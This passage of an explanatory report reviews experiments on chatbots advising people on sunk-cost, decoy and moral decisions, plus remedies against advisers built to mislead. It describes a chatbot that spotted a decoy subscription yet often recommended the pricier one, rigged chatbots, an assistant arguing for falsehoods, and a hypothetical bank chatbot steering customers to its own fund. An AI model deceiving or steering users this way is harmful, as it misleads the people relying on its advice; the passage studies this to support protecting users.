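The ordinary chatbot helped people in the first three tasks and misled them in the fourth. In the fourth, it recognised the inferior subscription as a decoy meant to make another expensive one look attractive, but often recommended the other one anyway. The reflective chatbot's effects were in the same directions but smaller, and none of those in the table was statistically significant. It seems to have had less influence, both helpful and harmful, which is different from helping people tell good advice from bad.

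It did make people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, though consistent answers are not necessarily better. When people later made similar decisions about sunk costs and decoys without AI, all the groups did about equally well, so there was no sign that either chatbot had taught them a lasting skill.

Many people also dropped out, particularly from the groups that had to use a chatbot. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% with the optional chatbot, 70% with the compulsory ordinary one and 65% with the compulsory reflective one. If the people who left were more prone to these errors, the chatbots would look better than they were. BIT calculates that in the worst case, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse. The comparison between the two compulsory chatbots is more reliable, because their drop-out rates were similar.

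### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

The advisers in these tests of explanations, cognitive forcing, averaging and reflective questions could be wrong, but none was trying to mislead users. Guo and Spiess's simulations also assumed an adviser on the user's side.

Researchers have tried a few other remedies against advisers instructed to mislead or steer people. Disclosing a commercial interest did little. People rejected more of a rigged chatbot's wrong answers when they received both payment and immediate feedback, and feedback alone made people warier of an assistant that always argued for falsehoods. The warning about political bias reduced persuasion, but the AI in that experiment was instructed to be truthful.

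Methods that help people catch an AI's honest mistakes could fail against deception, because a deceptive adviser would hide the clues that honest mistakes often leave. For example, an explanation can show that an honest AI misread a photograph, but a deceptive adviser would choose the explanation that sounded best. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant that could argue its case persuaded people far more often than a one-line message did.

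Accuracy figures could also mislead people. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 95% of general financial questions correctly but always recommends the bank's own fund, even when another is better. A customer who sees the 95% figure has more reason to follow the chatbot's advice, but doesn't learn that its fund recommendations are biased. To protect her, someone independent of the bank would have to measure the chatbot's accuracy on questions where the bank stands to gain from the customer's choice.
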